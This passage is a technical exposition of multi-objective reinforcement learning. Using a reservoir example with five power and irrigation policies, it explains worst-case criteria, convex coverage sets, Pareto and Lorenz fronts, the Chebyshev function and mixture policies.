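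An operator who has policies A, B and D and learns the weight before choosing one is guaranteed a utility of at least about 6.15. This minimum occurs at the weight where B and D are equally good. A single mixture policy, which picks one of several policies at random at the start, can guarantee the same utility. Running B with probability 10/13 and D with probability 3/13 gives a value vector of about (6.15, 6.15), so the utility is about 6.15 at every weight. The whole set is therefore no better than this mixture in the worst case, but its average utility is much higher, at 7.75 compared with 6.15.

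Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that maximin generally leads to conservative policies, and they prefer minimax regret. A policy's regret at a given weight is how much less utility it gives than the best policy for that weight. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which limits how much better any other choice could turn out to be.

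The two criteria can lead to different choices. Suppose the irrigation weight is between 0 and 0.5, and the operator must choose one of the five policies without a lottery. B is the maximin choice because its utility never falls below 6.5, while A's can fall to 5. A is the minimax regret choice because it is never more than 1.5 units worse than the best policy, while B can be 2 units worse. If all weights in this range are equally likely, A also has the higher average utility, at 7.5 compared with 7.25 for B.

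One can also prepare a set of policies for the worst case. In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent will see the reward before choosing from the set. Their algorithm finds the reward for which the current set does worst, trains a new policy for that reward and repeats. They tested the sets on 500 random rewards in a small grid world with items to collect or avoid. The algorithm needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1. Two simpler methods, which trained policies on random rewards or on one feature at a time, needed seven and nine. Zahavy and colleagues found this a bit surprising because they had designed the algorithm for the worst case, not the average.

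Even someone who wants only one policy may have to compute the undominated set first. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) uses this set to find the minimax regret policy, which can be a mixture of undominated policies. For the reservoir with weights from 0 to 1, the minimax regret policy is the lottery between B and D described above. Its regret is at most 3.85, compared with 5 for B alone. In larger problems the undominated set can be enormous, and Oh and Kim report that computing it takes much longer than then finding the policy.

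## Assuming that utility is linear

The undominated set is often much smaller if the user's utility is linear, and much of the field assumes that it is. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, say linear weights are ubiquitous because they are interpretable and keep algorithms simple. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many methods that look different still maximise a weighted sum. One of them improves a single objective while holding the others above set levels, which amounts to maximising a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

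With d objectives, the weights form a vector **w** of d non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The utility of a policy π is

**w** · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … + w_dV_d(π)

With two objectives, one number determines both weights. From here on, w stands for the weight on power at the reservoir, so irrigation has a weight of 1 − w. (The previous section used w for the irrigation weight.)

### An ordinary problem for every weight vector

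Linear utility is convenient because the weights can move from the value vector to the individual rewards:

**w** · V(π) = **w** · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[**w** · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)]

= E[**w** · r₀ + γ(**w** · r₁) + γ²(**w** · r₂) + …]

The weights can move inside the expectation because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. They can then move inside the sum over time because weighting a total is the same as weighting each part and adding the results. The last line is the expected return of an ordinary MDP whose reward at each step is the single number **w** · r.

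Suppose the reservoir returns (2, 1) in one month and (1, 3) in the next, with γ = 0.9. The discounted totals are (2.9, 3.7), and their average with equal weights is 3.3. Weighting each month's rewards first gives 1.5 and 2, and their discounted total is also 1.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.3. The two orders can give different values when utility is non-linear, as in the earlier case of the user who counts only the worse result.

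The derivation also needs all objectives to have the same discount factor, which the definition of a MOMDP assumes. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example in which they differ. An agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1, working forever is worth 3, and playing once before working forever is worth 3.2, which is the best plan. But the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it plays again, and keeps playing forever. To carry out the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played. A power company and a farming community might well discount the future differently, and maximizing a weighted sum of their values would then no longer be an ordinary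 MDP with the same states.

With a shared discount factor, every weight vector gives an ordinary MDP. If there are finitely many states and actions, the deterministic stationary policies include a best one for every weight vector, even if the user also allows policies that use randomness or memory. The number of deterministic stationary policies is finite. Ten states with three actions each, for example, allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A finite problem therefore always has a finite coverage set for linear utility, as Roijers and colleagues point out.

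In White's example from the first section, repeating a single action gave (30, 0) or (0, 30), and alternating gave about (15.8, 14.2). With equal weights, all three are worth 15. With any other weights, repeating one of the two actions is better than alternating, so a user with linear utility never needs the agent to alternate.

### The convex hull and the convex coverage set

The undominated set for linear utility is called the convex hull (CH). It contains every policy that maximises **w** · V(π) for at least one weight vector **w**. A coverage set for linear utility is called a convex coverage set (CCS). The formulas are those of the previous section, with **w** · V(π) in place of u(V(π)).

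The name "convex hull" comes from geometry, where it means the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. A rubber band stretched around a plot of the five reservoir policies would touch A, B, D and E. E is a corner because of its low power and low irrigation, which no user wants. In multi-objective learning, the convex hull includes only the side of the shape that faces higher values, so it contains A, B and D. This depends on the weights being non-negative. Rodriguez-Soto allows any real numbers as weights, which would add E to the hull because it is the best policy for someone who dislikes power and irrigation equally.

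Many papers use "convex hull" and "CCS" interchangeably. This does little harm when only deterministic stationary policies are available, but the two sets differ greatly when the user allows lotteries. If B and D have the same utility at some weight, so does every lottery between them. The hull then contains infinitely many policies, but a CCS can leave out all of these lotteries.

A CCS can also leave out policies that are in the hull only because a weight can be zero. Suppose a release schedule gave (−2, 10) because it used power for pumping. It would tie with D when power has zero weight, even though D gives more power and the same irrigation.

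### The reservoir's upper envelope

Each reservoir policy has a utility that changes in a straight line as w goes from 0 to 1:

- A: 10w
- B: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w
- C: 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w
- D: 10(1 − w) = 10 − 10w

E's line, 5 − 2w, is always 1 below C's. D and B are equal when 10 − 10w = 5 + 3w, so w = 5/13, or about 0.385. B and A are equal when 5 + 3w = 10w, so w = 5/7, or about 0.714.

| Weight on power, w | A | B | C | D | Best |
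|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 10 | D |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 7.5 | D |
| 5/13 | 3.85 | 6.15 | 5.23 | 6.15 | B and D |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 | B |
| 5/7 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 4.57 | 2.86 | A and B |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | A |

C is never best, because it beats B only when w is below 1/5 and beats D only when w is above 1/2. It comes closest at w = 5/13, where it is 12/13 of a unit behind the best policy. A, B and D are each the only best policy for some weights, so every CCS must contain all three.

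The upper envelope is the highest line at each weight. It follows D's line down to a value of about 6.15, then B's line up to about 7.14, and then A's line up to 10. The envelope is piecewise linear (made of straight pieces) and convex, because its slope increases at each breakpoint, from −10 to 3 to 10. Any maximum of straight lines has this shape. Between any two weights, the envelope never rises above the straight line joining its values at those weights. Some algorithms use this bound to decide where to look for missing policies.

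The same shape appears in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the whole state and so keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. If a plan is worth 10 in one hidden state and 0 in another, its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by the belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Sondik with proving, in the early 1970s, that the best value over finitely many steps is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. *Perseus* (2011), which presents a method for solving POMDPs, describes how each linear piece is best in its own region of beliefs, and these regions divide up all possible beliefs. At the reservoir, the weight intervals for D, B and A divide up the range from 0 to 1 in the same way.

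White and Kim made the connection between weights and beliefs exact in 1980, as Roijers and colleagues explain. If only one objective counts and the agent doesn't know which, a weight of 0.4 on power becomes a 40% belief that power is that objective. The agent sees the ordinary state perfectly but never gets evidence about the true objective, so this belief never changes.

Converting a MOMDP into a POMDP lets researchers borrow theorems and algorithms from work on POMDPs. Hayes and colleagues add that the objectives take the place of the hidden states, so a method that is too slow for POMDPs with many states may work well for a MOMDP with two or three objectives. But using a general POMDP method after the conversion can be wasteful. No algorithm can solve every POMDP that runs forever, whereas the CCS of a finite MOMDP can be computed exactly.

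### Which users have linear utility

Utility is most clearly linear when the user sells everything at market prices. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine where different policies yield different amounts of several minerals. A policy's income is the sum of each mineral's weight in kilos times its price per kilo. Dividing all prices by their sum turns them into weights without changing which policy earns the most. If irrigation sells for 1 and power for p, the weight on power is p/(1 + p), so the breakpoints 5/13 and 5/7 correspond to the power prices of 0.625 and 2.5 in the earlier example.

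Even then, the seller has to be small enough not to affect the price. If the reservoir supplied most of a region's power, selling more could push the price down, and income would no longer be a weighted sum with fixed weights. The seller must also care only about average income, not about risks such as going bankrupt in a bad year.

The seller's satisfaction may not rise in proportion to income, though. Rich operators may care less about an extra unit of income than poor ones, so their utility might be the square root of the weighted sum. At equal weights, B then scores √6.5 ≈ 2.55, while A, C and D each score √5 ≈ 2.24, so B is still best. Rodriguez-Soto proves that under SER, any strictly increasing function of a weighted sum has the same best policies as the weighted sum itself. The CCS therefore also contains a best policy for users with this kind of curved utility, even if the shape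 of the curve is unknown.

This covers only functions that depend on the objectives through a single weighted sum. For example, the product of power and irrigation is 0 for A and D and 24 for C. A weighted sum ranks A and D equally only if w = 0.5, but then C ties with them, so no increasing function of a weighted sum gives the same ranking as the product.

The result also fails under ESR. Suppose one policy has a weighted return of 0 in half of all runs and 13 in the other half, while another always has 5. The average returns are 6.5 and 5, but the average square roots are about 1.80 and 2.24, so the ranking reverses.

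Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single reward ranks all policies exactly as the user does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. A single reward therefore can't represent ranking policies by the objective they do worst on, or maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold, except in degenerate cases.

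Skalse and Abate's standard is strict because the reward must also rank the bad policies correctly. They defend this by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic stationary policy. An engineer could therefore write a reward for C, provided that C is stationary. But this reward wouldn't be a weighted sum of power and irrigation, and the engineer would first have to know that the user wanted C.

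Roijers and colleagues use the mine to show the harm the assumption can do. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has both but in smaller amounts. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the mixed site is poor enough, it doesn't score highest under any weights, so an algorithm that assumes linear utility discards it and the owner may never learn that it was an option.

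Experiments give a more mixed picture of weighted sums. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared them with the Chebyshev function, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. The agent trained with 64 different weight vectors in a grid world with four rooms and three objectives. Weighted sums tended to favour policies that maximised one objective, while the Chebyshev function favoured balance. Although the Chebyshev function can in principle select more policies, weighted sums found more solutions, and their set covered almost twice as large a volume of possible results. One likely reason is that the learning algorithm, a version of Q-learning, relies on rewards that add up over time, which the Chebyshev function doesn't provide.

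### Why weights don't translate simply into results

Even a user with linear utility can find weights hard to use. If the weight on power rises from 0.38 to 0.39, the best policy changes from D to B, so power jumps from 0 to 8 and irrigation falls from 10 to 5. Raising the weight from 0.39 to 0.71 changes nothing. At 0.72, the best policy becomes A, which adds 2 units of power and removes all the irrigation. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants twice as much power can't simply double its weight.

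Trying evenly spaced weights can therefore waste effort. Training at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 produces D twice, B once and A twice. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such duplicates as one weakness of fixed weights, because they leave fewer distinct policies to choose from later.

Weights also depend on the units of measurement. If the operator measures power in units half as large, all the power figures double and the breakpoints move to 5/21 and 5/9, or about 0.24 and 0.56. A weight of 0.6, which used to select B, now selects A, although neither the reservoir nor the operator's wishes have changed. A statement such as "power is 60% of what matters" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the units.

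De las Heras Molins and colleagues point to a common, often unstated assumption that an objective's result rises with its weight. If the best policy is used at every weight, raising an objective's weight never lowers its result when there are two objectives, but it can when there are three or more. Suppose one policy gives (5, 10, 0) and another gives (4, 0, 10). The first is best under weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the second is best under weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The first objective's result falls from 5 to 4 even though its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because the other two weights have changed as well.

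One remedy is to let users describe the results they want and have a program search for suitable weights. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes such a system, built at the telecom company Ericsson and tested in a simulated 5G network. A language model turns the network operator's request into objectives and limits. An optimiser then tries out weights, using earlier results to choose which to try next. A controller trained for many different weights runs the network with the ones the optimiser chooses.

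A similar search would work for a reservoir operator who wants at least 5 units of irrigation and as much power as possible, because any weight between 5/13 and 5/7 selects B. If the minimum rises to 6 units, the operator needs C, but no weight selects it, so the search would end at D, which produces no power.

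## Assuming only that more is better

A user who needs at least 6 units of irrigation and then wants as much power as possible has a sensible preference that no weighted sum can express. This preference does fit a weaker assumption, that getting more of one objective without losing any of the others never makes the user worse off. That assumption still rules out policy E but not policy C.

### Never worse or always better

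The assumption has a weak form and a strict form. A utility function u is monotonically increasing, or weakly increasing, if u(v) ≥ u(v′) whenever v is at least as high as v′ in every objective. It is strictly increasing if u(v) > u(v′) whenever v is also higher in at least one objective.

Suppose the user cares only about irrigation, and the farmers can use only 5 units of it. The utility is then the amount of irrigation, capped at 5. This function is weakly but not strictly increasing, because a sixth unit leaves the utility unchanged. B, C, D and E all have a utility of 5, so E is among the best policies for this user. The undominated set for weakly increasing functions therefore contains all five policies, but the set for strictly increasing functions contains only A, B, C and D.

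B is at least as good as E in both columns, so no increasing function of either kind ranks E above B. E is never best under the strict assumption, and although it can tie with B for best under the weak one, a user who would be happy with E can have B instead. An operator can therefore make the weaker assumption, which is easier to defend, without adding any policies to the coverage set.

The terms vary between papers. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) uses "strongly increasing" for what Roijers and colleagues call "strictly increasing". It uses "strictly increasing" for functions that are certain to rise only when every objective rises. The minimum of two objectives is strictly increasing only in this second sense, because it is 1 for both (1, 2) and (1, 1).

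### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

A value vector v Pareto-dominates another vector v′, written v ≻ v′, if v is at least as high as v′ in every objective and higher in at least one. In the reservoir example, B and C each dominate E, and none of A, B, C and D dominates another.

The Pareto front contains every policy that no other policy dominates:

PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : ∄π′ ∈ Π such that V(π′) ≻ V(π)}

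Here ∄ means "there is no". A Pareto coverage set is a subset of the front. For every policy in Π, it contains a policy that either dominates that policy or has the same value vector. The smallest such set has one policy for each value vector on the front.

These definitions don't involve utility, but the front is exactly the undominated set for strictly increasing utility functions. Rodriguez-Soto calls this equivalence easy to prove.

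A dominated policy is never best for a user whose utility function u is strictly increasing. If V(π′) ≻ V(π), then by definition u(V(π′)) > u(V(π)), so every such user prefers π′ to π.

Conversely, every policy on the front is best for some strictly increasing function. Let V be the value vector of a policy π on the front, and let h be an increasing function whose values lie between 0 and 1, such as h(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Define

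u(v) = h(v₁ + … + v_d) + 1, if v is at least as high as V in every objective

u(v) = h(v₁ + … + v_d), otherwise

This function is strictly increasing. If v dominates v′, then v has the larger sum. It also gets the bonus of 1 whenever v′ does, because v is at least as high as v′ in every objective and v′ is then at least as high as V. So v has the larger h.

The policy π is also best for this function. It gets the bonus, so its utility is above 1, while every policy without the bonus has utility below 1. Any other policy with the bonus is at least as high as V in every objective. Since no policy dominates π, that policy must have the value vector V, and so the same utility as π.

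For C, the bonus requires at least 4 units of power and 6 of irrigation. Only C meets both requirements, so its utility is almost 2 and the others stay below 1. A town with contracts for exactly these amounts might have preferences like this, valuing anything beyond the contracts only slightly. As long as nobody can rule out such a user, C has to stay in the set.

### The Chebyshev function

The function in the proof jumps when a result reaches V, and one might suspect that C is best only because of the jump. The Chebyshev function (also spelled Tchebycheff) selects C without one. It scores a result by its largest weighted distance from a reference point p:

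ψ(v) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ|

Suppose the reference point is (10, 10), which combines the highest power and the highest irrigation in the reservoir table. The weights are 1/6 for power and 1/4 for irrigation.

| Policy | Weighted power shortfall | Weighted irrigation shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1.67 | 0 | −1.67 |
| E | 1.17 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

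C has the best score. The weights are the reciprocals of C's shortfalls, which are 6 for power and 4 for irrigation. The same method works for any policy on the front if the reference point is higher than the policy's value in every objective. (For A, the reference point could be (11, 11), which avoids dividing by a shortfall of 0.) The policy then scores −1. A rival that scores at least −1 can't have a larger shortfall in any objective, so it is at least as high in all of them. Because the policy is on the front, the rival must have the same value vector. Roijers and colleagues credit Perny and Weng (2010) with showing that the Chebyshev function can make any policy on the front optimal.

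B and E tie in the table even though B dominates E. The function depends only on the larger shortfall, which is irrigation for both, so B's 5 extra units of power don't affect its score. The function is therefore only weakly increasing, and if two policies tied for first place this way, an algorithm could return the dominated one. The usual remedy is to subtract a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls as well. With a multiple of 0.01, B scores −1.266 and E scores −1.274, and C is still first with −1.02. Röpke and colleagues use this augmented version in their algorithm.

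The reference point also has to be optimistic, meaning at least as high as anything the agent can achieve. With a reference point of (3, 5), E would get a perfect score of 0, because the formula penalises a surplus as much as a shortfall.

### If the user allows only deterministic policies

Whether a policy is on the front depends on its competitors. In White's example, where the three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), no stationary deterministic policy dominates another. Taking the (1, 1) action forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) in each objective. An agent that alternates between the other two actions, starting with (3, 0), gets

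(3/(1 − γ²), 3γ/(1 − γ²))

For comparison, 1/(1 − γ) equals (1 + γ)/(1 − γ²). Alternating is always better in the first objective, because 3 is greater than 1 + γ. It is better in the second when 3γ is greater than 1 + γ, that is, when γ is above 0.5. The (1, 1) policy is then no longer on the Pareto front if the user allows policies that keep track of time. A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies therefore has to include non-stationary ones.

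This can make the set very large. In White's example, every sequence of (3, 0) and (0, 3) actions is on the front, because its two values add up to 3/(1 − γ). A policy that dominated it would need a higher total, and no policy has one. An agent can take the (3, 0) action any number of times before switching to (0, 3) for good, and each number gives a different value vector. Even the smallest Pareto coverage set is therefore infinite, while a convex coverage set needs only two policies.

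Roijers and colleagues describe how to keep the set manageable by accepting a small slack ε. For every policy, the set then needs to contain one that is at most ε worse in each objective. With ε = 1, the reservoir operator could drop C, because B provides only 1 unit less irrigation. But ε doesn't limit the loss of utility, and B's 5 units of irrigation may be worthless to a user who needs 6.

The best action can depend on past rewards as well as time. Roijers and colleagues imagine an agent that reaches a state with total rewards so far of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and then chooses between (4, 4) and (0, 5). The user's utility is the lower of the two average totals. Suppose both histories are equally likely. Always choosing (4, 4) gives an average total of (8, 5.5), with a utility of 5.5, and always choosing (0, 5) gives (4, 6.5), with a utility of 4. An agent that remembers its past rewards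 can choose (0, 5) after (5, 0) and (4, 4) after (3, 3), which gives (6, 6), with a utility of 6.

Under SER, the opposite rule would also average (6, 6). The history helps here only because it lets the agent make each choice half the time, and a coin flip would do that equally well if the user allowed random choices.

Agents can learn non-stationary policies of this kind. Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* and reported substantial improvements over stationary deterministic policies. In *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, d’Almeida and Mossé (2026) point out that some users may still prefer stationary policies because they always take the same action in the same state, which makes them predictable. If the user accepts only such policies, White's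 (1, 1) policy is on the Pareto front again.

### If the user allows lotteries

The value vector of a mixture policy, which draws one of several policies by lot at the start, is the average of theirs, weighted by the probabilities. Running B with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4 gives

- power: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8
- irrigation: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7

This dominates C's (4, 6), as does any lottery that picks B with a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and D otherwise. The operator who needs an average of 6 units of irrigation can choose B with probability 0.8, which gives (6.4, 6), or 60% more power than C. A lottery that picks B with probability 0.65 scores about −0.81 on the Chebyshev function that ranked C first, which is higher than C's score.

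Some lotteries are poor choices. For example, an even chance of A or D gives (5, 5) on average, which B dominates. Roijers and colleagues advise mixing only neighbouring policies, such as A and B or B and D. In a plot of power against irrigation, the lines from A to B and from B to D form the new Pareto front.

The reservoir illustrates a general result. In a finite MOMDP, if the user accepts lotteries and SER is the right criterion, a convex coverage set (CCS) is enough for every increasing utility function, linear or not. The proof has to show that for any policy π, some mixture of policies from the CCS is at least as good in every objective.

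Let M be the set of all vectors that some mixture of CCS policies matches or exceeds in every objective. M is convex, because a lottery between two mixtures is also a mixture. It is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Suppose V(π) lies outside M. Then, by the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a weight vector **w** such that **w** · V(π) is greater than **w** · m for every m in M.

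None of these weights can be negative, because M contains vectors with arbitrarily low values in any objective, and a negative weight would give them arbitrarily high weighted sums. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1, so they define an ordinary linear utility function. But π has a higher utility under this function than every policy in the CCS, which contradicts the definition of a CCS. So V(π) must be in M, and some mixture is at least as good as π in every objective. Every increasing function gives that mixture at least as much utility as π.

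So if an increasing utility function has a best policy, which isn't guaranteed, some mixture of CCS policies is equally good. The agent only has to learn a finite set of policies, which the user can later mix to get infinitely many trade-offs.

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study problems in which the agent minimises several long-run average costs. They prove that an optimal policy for a strictly increasing function can be a lottery over at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives. The achievable results form a solid with flat faces, and the front lies on its surface. With three objectives, a face is a polygon, and every point in a polygon is a weighted average of at most three of its corners. With two objectives, as at the reservoir, two policies are enough.

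Instead of picking a policy at random at the start, the agent can follow a single stationary stochastic policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that such policies can produce every achievable value vector. In the setting of Luo and Pappas, neighbouring corners correspond to policies that differ in a single state, so the agent needs to randomise only there. The probability of each action depends on how often the two policies visit that state. If one policy visits it twice as often as the other, the agent must choose that policy's action with probability 2/3 to get an equal mix of their value vectors.

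Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the value vectors of stationary stochastic policies form a convex set, although researchers had long believed such sets were irregular. Every value vector on the front therefore maximises some weighted sum. But trying out weights is a poor way to find a lottery. A weight of 5/13 on power gives B, D and all lotteries between them the same utility, so an algorithm could return any of them, while a slightly different weight makes it return B or D. Lu and colleagues found the same problem in general, and they change the rewards so that the agent benefits from randomising.

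*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) favours the Chebyshev function over weighted sums, partly because weighted sums are guaranteed to reach the whole front only if policies can be stochastic. If the user accepts lotteries, it is simpler to find the corners of the front with weighted sums and choose the probability of using each one later.

### Which set to compute

Roijers and colleagues combine these results in a taxonomy of what an agent has to learn under SER:

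| Utility function | Only deterministic policies | Stochastic policies too |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and known | One deterministic stationary policy | One deterministic stationary policy |
| Linear and unknown | CCS of deterministic stationary policies | CCS of deterministic stationary policies |
| Increasing and known | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
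| Increasing and unknown | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones | CCS of deterministic stationary policies |

A full Pareto coverage set is necessary in only one case, when the utility function is unknown and may be non-linear and the user refuses stochastic policies. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising, since Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept for problems with several objectives. In the reservoir example with five policies, this is the only case in which a coverage set has to contain C. If the utility function is known, C can still be the one policy to learn, for example when the user needs 6 units of irrigation and refuses stochastic policies.

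The taxonomy also helps in judging algorithms. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, sort existing methods into its cells and observe that some papers use "Pareto coverage set" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, although their methods can find only the latter. This does no harm to a user who accepts lotteries, but one who insists on deterministic policies may think they are seeing every reasonable option when C is missing.

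That user is also the hardest to serve. Röpke and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier algorithm that could produce a Pareto front of deterministic policies with memory in general MOMDPs.

### When lotteries are unacceptable

Whether C is worth learning therefore depends on whether the user would accept a lottery instead. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, though they too make an exception for medical treatment. Röpke and colleagues say that safety, accountability and interpretability are common reasons to prefer deterministic policies.

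The lottery between B and D raises the question of accountability. Whenever the draw selects D, the region gets no power, and the operator can give no reason except the draw. Unlike rainfall, which is also random, the draw is something the operator has to justify.

In other cases randomness is harmless or even useful. Deschamps and colleagues suggest randomizing the routes of a fleet of self-driving cars so that they don't jam the same road. They also describe a delivery company with two large clients, for which randomness is a problem. A lottery between serving only one client and serving only the other is fair on average, but in each run one client gets nothing and may end the contract. ESR reflects this problem, but SER doesn't because it depends only on average returns.

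Refusing lotteries can leave a user worse off. The operator who needs 6 units of irrigation gets 6.4 units of power with a lottery and 4 without one. A user with linear utility loses nothing by refusing them.

A fixed schedule of policies can sometimes replace the lottery. In White's example with γ = 0.9, tossing a fair coin to choose between the (3, 0) and (0, 3) policies gives an expected return of (15, 15), and alternating between them gives about (15.8, 14.2) without any randomness. At the reservoir, the operator could run B in three years out of five and D in the other two. If every year started with the same amount of water, the yearly average would match that of a lottery that picks B with probability 0.6, and people in the region would know in advance which years would have no power.

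### When more is not better

The assumption that more is better can also be wrong. Hayes and colleagues mention that people who live around a lake want its level to stay within a certain range, because a high lake may flood and a low one is bad for recreation and the environment. If the lake level is an objective, a policy that keeps the lake at the ideal level is dominated by one that keeps it higher and does equally well on the other objectives. An algorithm that looks for the Pareto front would then discard the policy these people want.

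This problem arises only when a surplus does harm, as under the earlier power contract with its fines. A useless surplus, like the farmers' sixth unit of irrigation, does not cause it, because a Pareto coverage set is enough when utility is weakly increasing.

The usual reply is to redefine the objective. Instead of using the lake level as the reward, the designer can use the negative of the distance between the level and the desired range at each step. A higher reward is then always better. The designer can also split the objective in two, with one reward for avoiding floods and another for avoiding water shortages.

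The new reward has to be in place before training, because the average distance from the desired range can't be calculated afterwards from the average level alone. Suppose the range is 4 to 6 metres, and a policy keeps the lake at 2 metres half of the time and at 8 metres the other half. The average level is 5 metres, the middle of the range, but the lake is never within the range. If the reward is the negative of the distance from the range, the agent gets −2 at every step.

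So the reply works only if the designer knows the target in advance. If boat owners and shoreline residents want different ranges, the designer can add a distance objective for each range, but each new objective tends to leave more policies on the front. In the extreme case, where nobody knows whether a user wants more or less of a quantity, the designer can include both the quantity and its negative as objectives. One policy can then dominate another only if both have exactly the same amount of that quantity. For example, if some users of the reservoir might want less power, B and C would no longer dominate E, and all five policies would be on the front.

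## Assumptions between linear and merely increasing

Assuming linear utility can exclude the policy a user wants. For example, it excludes C even if the operator needs 6 units of irrigation and refuses lotteries. Assuming only that more is better keeps C, but Teoh and colleagues warn that the Pareto front can become too large to learn. Roijers and colleagues add that the number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and they mention a jet engine controller with eight objectives.

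Designers often know more about the utility function than that it is increasing, even when they can't assume it is linear. They may know roughly what irrigation is worth, or that the user wants to treat several towns equally. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues knew of no property of utility functions other than linearity that anyone had used to solve MOMDPs, although they mentioned new work that year on fairness between objectives. Researchers have since developed algorithms based on fairness and on families of non-linear functions.

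### A known range of weights

Suppose utility is linear and the operator is sure that w, the weight on power, lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Policy B is best when w is between 5/13 (about 0.385) and 5/7 (about 0.714), so the operator needs only B.

An algorithm can find this out from each policy's utilities at 0.4 and 0.7 alone. Any weight between them is a weighted average of the two, so a policy's utility at that weight is the same weighted average of its utilities at 0.4 and 0.7.

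| Policy | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 |
| B | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| C | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| D | 6 | 3 |
| E | 4.2 | 3.6 |

B has the highest utility in both columns, so it is best at every weight in between. The columns act as two new objectives, and a convex coverage set for these objectives covers exactly the weights in the range. With more than two original objectives, the designer needs one new objective for each corner of the region of possible weights.

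The risk is that the range is wrong. B's utility falls 1.3 units further behind D's for every 0.1 that w is below 5/13, and 0.7 units further behind A's for every 0.1 that w is above 5/7. A small error loses little utility at this reservoir, but a user who cares only about irrigation gets a utility of 5 from B instead of 10 from D.

### Preferring an even division

Sometimes each objective measures the welfare of a different person or group, and the user wants to divide the benefits evenly. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) starts from a transfer principle, which holds that moving some reward from a better-off objective to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the amount is no larger than the gap between them. By this principle, (10, 10) is better than (14, 6).

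Combining the transfer principle with the assumption that more is better gives Lorenz dominance, which economists use to compare income distributions. To apply it, one sorts the entries of a value vector from lowest to highest and adds them up step by step:

L(v) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍d₎), where v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍d₎

One value vector Lorenz-dominates another if its L(v) Pareto-dominates the other's. With two objectives, L(v) consists of the lower result and the total.

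| Policy | Lower result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 13 |
| C | 4 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E | 3 | 8 |

B has the highest lower result and the highest total, so it Lorenz-dominates all the others. Moving 5 units from irrigation to power turns D, (0, 10), into (5, 5), and adding 3 units of power gives B, (8, 5), so anyone who accepts both principles must prefer B to D. Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that such a sequence of transfers and improvements exists whenever one vector Lorenz-dominates another.

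Transfers make sense only if the objectives have comparable units. If the operator measures power in units half as large, B becomes (16, 5) and C becomes (8, 6). C's lower value is now higher than any other policy's lower value, so the Lorenz front, the set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates, contains both B and C. Roijers and colleagues call fairness a strong assumption that applies less broadly than Pareto optimality. The assumption is easier to defend when each objective is, say, the share of one town's needs that the reservoir meets.

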